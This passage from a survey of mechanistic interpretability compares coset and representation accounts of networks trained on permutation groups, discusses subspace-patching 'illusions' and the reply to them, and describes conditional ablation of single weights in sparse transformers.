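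In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns each element x a matrix ρ(x) such that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings store ρ(x) and ρ(y), the neurons multiply them, and the unembedding compares the product with every possible answer z. The comparison uses the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹), which is largest when z = xy because the three matrices then multiply to the identity.

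Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reached a different conclusion. When they plotted l(x) for individual neurons, they saw only a few distinct values, each shared by all the rearrangements in a coset, one of the equal-sized pieces into which a subgroup divides a group. The right inputs had the same property. Across 228 networks trained on S₅ and the larger group S₆, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within such cosets than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all.

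They proposed that each neuron tests one fact about the product xy, where y acts first. Suppose a neuron tests whether xy moves item 1 to place 5. If y moves item 1 to place k, x must move the item at place k to place 5. Each of the five places has a different value, either 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The neuron's left input is the value of the place from which x moves an item to place 5. Its right input is minus the value of the place to which y moves item 1. The inputs sum to zero only if these places match. For example, if y moves item 1 to place 2 and x moves the item at place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0.

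The neuron therefore outputs zero when the fact is true. When the fact is false, the sum can be positive or negative, and a second neuron with the signs reversed is active when it is negative. The output weights then raise the scores of answers for which the fact is false. Five items give 25 such facts, which together determine the product.

#### Which sides the teams examined

Stander and colleagues noticed the cosets on the input side, which might suggest that the choice of side caused the disagreement. But both accounts cover both ends of the network:

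| | Input side | Hidden neurons | Output side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | Matrices for x and y | Multiply the matrices | Matrices for the inverses of possible answers |
| Stander and colleagues | Values constant on cosets | Test facts about the product | Raise or lower whole cosets of answers |

Like Chughtai and colleagues, Stander and colleagues found that the weights concentrate on particular irreducible representations, but they attributed this to the cosets. They could not find stored matrices or matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, which tracks whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The matrices in that case are just the numbers 1 and −1, so multiplying them is equivalent to tracking cosets.

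The output weights supported the coset account. Among neurons for the same coset, their average correlation was 81.4%. Among neurons that belonged only to the same family of related subgroups, it was about zero, even though many of those neurons shared a representation. Output weights can therefore help distinguish the two explanations, though both teams had considered them.

The more important difference was that the teams used different coordinates to describe the same list of numbers for each neuron. Chughtai and colleagues expressed the values in terms of representation matrices, while Stander and colleagues found the blocks by looking at the value for each rearrangement.

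#### When both descriptions fit

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had found real properties of the neurons. In a simple example, three items sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. Each of the six ways to rearrange them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can represent.

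Suppose a neuron responds to the position of the first corner after the rearrangement, by taking its dot product with a unit vector at 15°. There are only three possible results:

| First corner moves to | Rearrangements that do this | Neuron's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0.97 |
| 120° | 2 | −0.26 |
| 240° | 2 | −0.71 |

The value is a combination of entries from the 2 × 2 matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues would expect, and it is the same for both rearrangements in each block of two, as Stander and colleagues would expect.

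Neither property implies the other. The trace of the matrix, which is 2 for the identity, 0 for the three reflections and −1 for the two rotations, uses only this representation but isn't constant on the blocks of any such division. A function with the values 1, 0 and 0 on the three blocks would be constant on each block, but it contains a constant part that belongs to a different representation. The values in the table have no constant part because they sum to zero. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input function has both properties exactly when it has the form in the example, where a representation moves a vector around a finite set and the neuron takes a dot product with the result.

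They also found a relationship between the two sides of each neuron that the earlier accounts lacked. Up to scaling, the three functions are

l(x) = b · ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′, u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′.

Here b and b′ come from the finite set of vectors, and a is the same for every neuron in the group. The same vectors determine both what the neuron reads and what it writes. The coset account required only that the output weights be lower on one coset than elsewhere, a condition that many different output weights satisfy.

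With one neuron for every pair of b and b′, the scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is correct. In the triangle example, the correct answer scores 1.67 and the best wrong answer scores 1.00. The calculation works for every x and y, so the network doesn't need to multiply the matrices explicitly.

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on S₅ learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The need for a neuron for every pair also explains this difference. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the more common one and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

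The choice of side explains little of the original disagreement, but connecting the two sides helped resolve it. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step unexplained, and Stander and colleagues had not fully specified how the inputs and outputs of different neurons fit together.

#### How well the combined account holds

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. They built an idealized network from each explanation and computed the margin by which it scores correct answers above the alternatives. If the real network's scores differ from the idealized ones by less than that margin, the real network must also be correct. A good explanation should make this proof faster than checking every input.

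The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅. The proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the coset explanation, because a partial explanation can be correct and still leave too much unspecified for a proof.

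Their own explanation also gave a bound of 0% for about half of the networks. In many of these, they found that the vector a varied between neurons or that some pairs of b and b′ were missing. All 100 networks had both properties the earlier teams had reported, so those properties alone don't show how a network combines its neurons.

The earlier interventions had not revealed this gap. Stander and colleagues reversed the sign of the left inputs, which reduced accuracy from almost 100% to 0%, and then reversed the signs of both inputs, which restored it. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that each neuron responded to positive and negative sums alike. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as the coset account predicts. But the results went in the same direction when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe.

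## Testing a reading taken from one side

The coset experiments show that an intervention can support a wrong explanation, so a label taken from one side of a matrix needs several kinds of test. Each check below detects a different error, and the checks that take the least effort come first.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the analysis on random or shuffled weights | The pattern comes from the dictionary, the search or the analyst, not from training |
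| 2. Use the read direction to predict when the component acts on real text | The input label is wrong, or describes something the stream rarely contains |
| 3. Use the write direction to predict what changes when the component is missing, then ablate it | The output label is wrong, or later layers ignore or erase the output |
| 4. Test whether the predicted trigger causes the predicted change | Both labels are right but belong to different mechanisms |

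### Running the checks

The control weights must go through the same procedure as the real ones. Millidge and Black used fully random matrices, which show whether the unembedding creates themes by itself. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix is a stricter control because it keeps the sizes of the individual weights. If the analyst searched for the best direction in the real weights, the same search must be run on the control, because an optimizer can find a direction that looks meaningful in almost any matrix.

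The test on real text should use passages that the analyst did not use to write the label. It should include near misses, since a component that responds to Paris may also respond to every other capital. A good result shows that the label predicts the component's activity, but not that the activity affects anything.

The ablation needs a specific prediction, such as "the logit of *French* will fall", because removing almost any component changes something. Removing a random component of similar size gives a baseline. The copy-suppression study instead kept only the predicted part of a head's output and measured how much of the head's effect remained.

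Even a component that passes these three checks can have the wrong description. Suppose a matrix contains two mechanisms, one that reads Paris and writes French and one that reads Berlin and writes German. An analyst finds "Paris" on the input side and "German" on the output side, and concludes that Paris promotes German. The matrix does respond to Paris, and removing it does lower German's logit on average:

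| Text mentions | Fall in French's logit | Fall in German's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0 |
| Berlin | 0 | 2 |
| Average, if both are equally common | 1 | 1 |

The analyst can test the link by adapting a method from *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026). The analyst removes the matrix everywhere, then restores it only on texts that mention Paris. German's logit is still 1 too low on average, so Paris can't be the trigger for German. Restoring the matrix only on texts that mention Berlin brings German's logit back completely. Methods that pair the two sides in advance, such as ASPD, need this check too.

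### A patch that joins two unrelated directions

The link can also fail within a single direction, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed for a popular kind of intervention. Subspace patching replaces a model's activity along one direction v with its activity on another text, and leaves everything else alone:

patched = base + (v · source − v · base) v.

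If the model then behaves as if it had read the other text, that isn't enough to conclude that v carries the relevant information. The formula uses v both to read the difference between the two texts and to write that difference back, and different parts of v can do the reading and the writing.

Suppose a layer has two hidden neurons. The first is 1 when Mary is the first name in the text and 0 otherwise, but the output matrix gives it zero weight. The second is always 0, although the output matrix gives it nonzero weight. The activations are (0, 0) on the base text and (1, 0) on the source text, so they differ by 1/√2 along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Patching adds that difference to the base activations along the same direction, which gives (0.5, 0.5).

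| Patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First neuron only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron only | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons in full | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The output changes only in the last row, even though the second neuron carried no information about the names. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected, because it lies in the output matrix's null space, and the second neuron's direction dormant, because it could affect the output but doesn't vary on real text. An analyst who tested v as a whole would find that it distinguishes the two texts and changes the output, and would wrongly conclude that the information in v affects the output.

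To detect this, they remove the part of v that lies in the null space and patch along what is left. In the example, that leaves (0, 1), and the patch has no effect.

MLP layers have many dimensions available for such combinations. GPT-2 Small's W_out maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual stream dimensions, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Suppose an earlier head sends a signal through the residual stream to a later head, past an MLP that plays no part in the task. The MLP's neurons still read the stream, so their activations probably carry the signal somewhere in the null space. Some pattern of neuron activations can also write the direction that the later head reads. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in most MLPs between two communicating components.

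#### Name prediction

They tested this on the name task in GPT-2 Small, where a signal from the inhibition heads determines which position the name movers avoid. They looked for directions that carry this position signal using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They trained one direction in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

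| What they patched | MLP: lead removed | MLP: answers changed | Stream: lead removed | Stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| All activity at that location | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The "lead" is how far the correct name's logit exceeds the wrong name's, and a figure above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average. For the stream, Makelov and colleagues used the null space of the three name movers' query matrices, because every direction in the stream can affect at least one later component.

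The MLP direction removed nearly half of the lead, but most of this effect disappeared without the null-space part. Replacing the activity of all the MLP's neurons slightly helped the correct name. The stream direction kept most of its effect under the same test, so DAS can find a faithful direction when it searches in the right place. A random control would also have cast doubt on the MLP direction. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

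#### Factual recall

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), describes 40 pairs of facts across eight relations. For each pair, the team trained a direction in an MLP so that patching along it changed one answer into the other, such as "Paris" into "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. These patches often succeeded with the full direction, but not after the team removed its null-space part. Replacing the whole MLP's activity had a negligible effect. The difference in activity between the two prompts had a cosine of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the direction and about 0.4 with the rest.

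Successfully editing a weight matrix shows that it can be made to write a new answer, but not that it stored the old one. The ROME method changes a fact by adding a rank-one component to W_out, and earlier work found that it succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with interventions along a single direction, and these interventions also depended almost entirely on the null space.

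### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They reproduced the main contrast in the name task, with about 70% of answers changed in the stream and 4% in the MLP. They agree that the geometry is common but regard it as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information. A layer's activity varies in whatever directions its inputs produce, and nothing prevents those directions from lying in the next matrix's null space.

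Wu and colleagues' main technical argument uses a toy network from the original paper that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The third neuron carries the signal, and patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the null-space part of this direction, patching raised the output only to 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so the test seems to reject a direction that does carry the signal.

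The result depends on the vector's length. Removing the null-space part leaves a vector shorter than 1, while a patch along a direction normally uses a unit vector. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 makes the output 5 again. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but it weakens it.) Rescaling doesn't fully fix the test, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has only one output, so only one direction remains after the null-space part is removed, and the test can't distinguish the two candidates.

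Makelov and colleagues noted that the labels in this network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden neurons' axes makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

The other objections concern the experiments:

- **Weak effect.** Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find any structure in the MLP.
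- **The measure.** The lead can shrink without changing the answer. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the lead is gone but the model still prefers that name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that half the lead is a lot for one component, because several components often share a signal and three such contributions would change the answer.
- **Overfitting.** In the factual-recall experiment, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only encode "give this answer". This is a serious objection to that experiment, and the conference version also says that the effect is strongest with small datasets. It doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

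### What remains in dispute

Both groups of researchers accept the algebra and mostly agree on the measurements, but they disagree about whether the MLP direction is part of the model's mechanism. The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and a patch along one direction would then separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because the effect also appears with random MLP weights and because near-perfect cancellation in layer after layer would be surprising. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which recommends patching in the residual stream and checking more than the final answer.

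Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, ask more generally whether an intervention puts the model into a state that real text never produces, such as (0.5, 0.5) in the two-neuron example. They found such states with several common methods, including DAS. They consider these states harmless for many claims if later layers ignore the difference, but potentially misleading if they activate a pathway that is normally inactive. An unnatural state can show that a direction is able to control the output, but it is poor evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

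In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to create cases with a known answer. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. On a pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways. So the gradient descent in DAS readily uses a shortcut if one exists.

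A better test for false successes kept later neurons' activations within their range on real text and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Measuring how far the patched state was from normal activity didn't expose them. On the pronoun task, the false successes tended to be closer to normal activity than the genuine ones.

By this test, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in the unmodified models depended on out-of-range activity. The exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the main directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious when Liu and Chen excluded only one or four of those directions. These figures don't settle how common the problem is, because in models with planted pathways the test caught 80–94% of wrong successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations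 of normal values.

### Explaining when a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim apply conditional ablation to single numbers in a weight matrix. They mainly study weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces most weights to be zero. In one, trained on Python code, about 99% of the weights are zero. In another, trained on simple stories, about 98% are. For comparison, they use two ordinary, or dense, models: a dense version of the story model and Pythia-70M.

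For each nonzero MLP weight they sampled, they did the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and record how much the model's predictions change at each token.
2. Show a language model the passages that account for 90% of the total change, and have it write up to 100 short Python functions that describe where the weight matters.
3. For each function, remove the weight everywhere except where the function holds, and measure the loss. Then do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function doesn't hold.
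4. Keep the best function and test it again on text that the language model hasn't seen.

The score in step 3 comes from the share of the damage that each restoration repairs:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored in some places − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the function holds lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead lowers the loss to 2.009, the recovery is 0.1, which the paper calls the inverse. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Both are 0.9 here, so the weight passes the threshold of 0.75.

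A function that is true everywhere would get a perfect score of 1 without explaining anything, so the function must be true on at most half of the tokens. With this limit, a function that picks tokens at random scores at most about 0.5.

The pass rates depend heavily on the text used for scoring:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
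| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

About one in eight Pythia weights seem to have an explanation before testing on new text, but almost none of these explanations hold up. In the sparse models, the pass rate was highest among the weights with the largest effects, at roughly a quarter. These rates exclude weights that are zero. The paper also counts zero weights as explained, which makes nearly the whole sparse model interpretable, but mainly because nearly all of its weights are zero.

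A single input label can describe only some of the weights in a neuron's read direction. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, with separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that looks like a detector of speech verbs has some weights that respond to words such as "said" and "whispered", and others that respond to "thought" and "believed" and reduce the neuron's activity.

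The method tests only the input side of a description. It shows when a weight affects the loss, but it doesn't predict which tokens gain or lose probability. The functions can also use only nearby tokens, which limits them on weights that depend on context. For a weight that helps the code model avoid closing a quotation too early, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. A weight that depends on meaning or on distant text would fail the test even if its explanation were correct.

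For ordinary dense models, the low pass rates are evidence against interpreting weights one at a time. The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them probably comes from sparsity, though this comparison covers only one pair of small models. Dense models may still have understandable parts. They can spread one mechanism over thousands of weights, each with an effect too small to measure reliably, and a neuron or rank-one component that combines those weights might still pass. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't test such components, but they hope to apply their method to dense models once researchers find a better way to divide up the weights.
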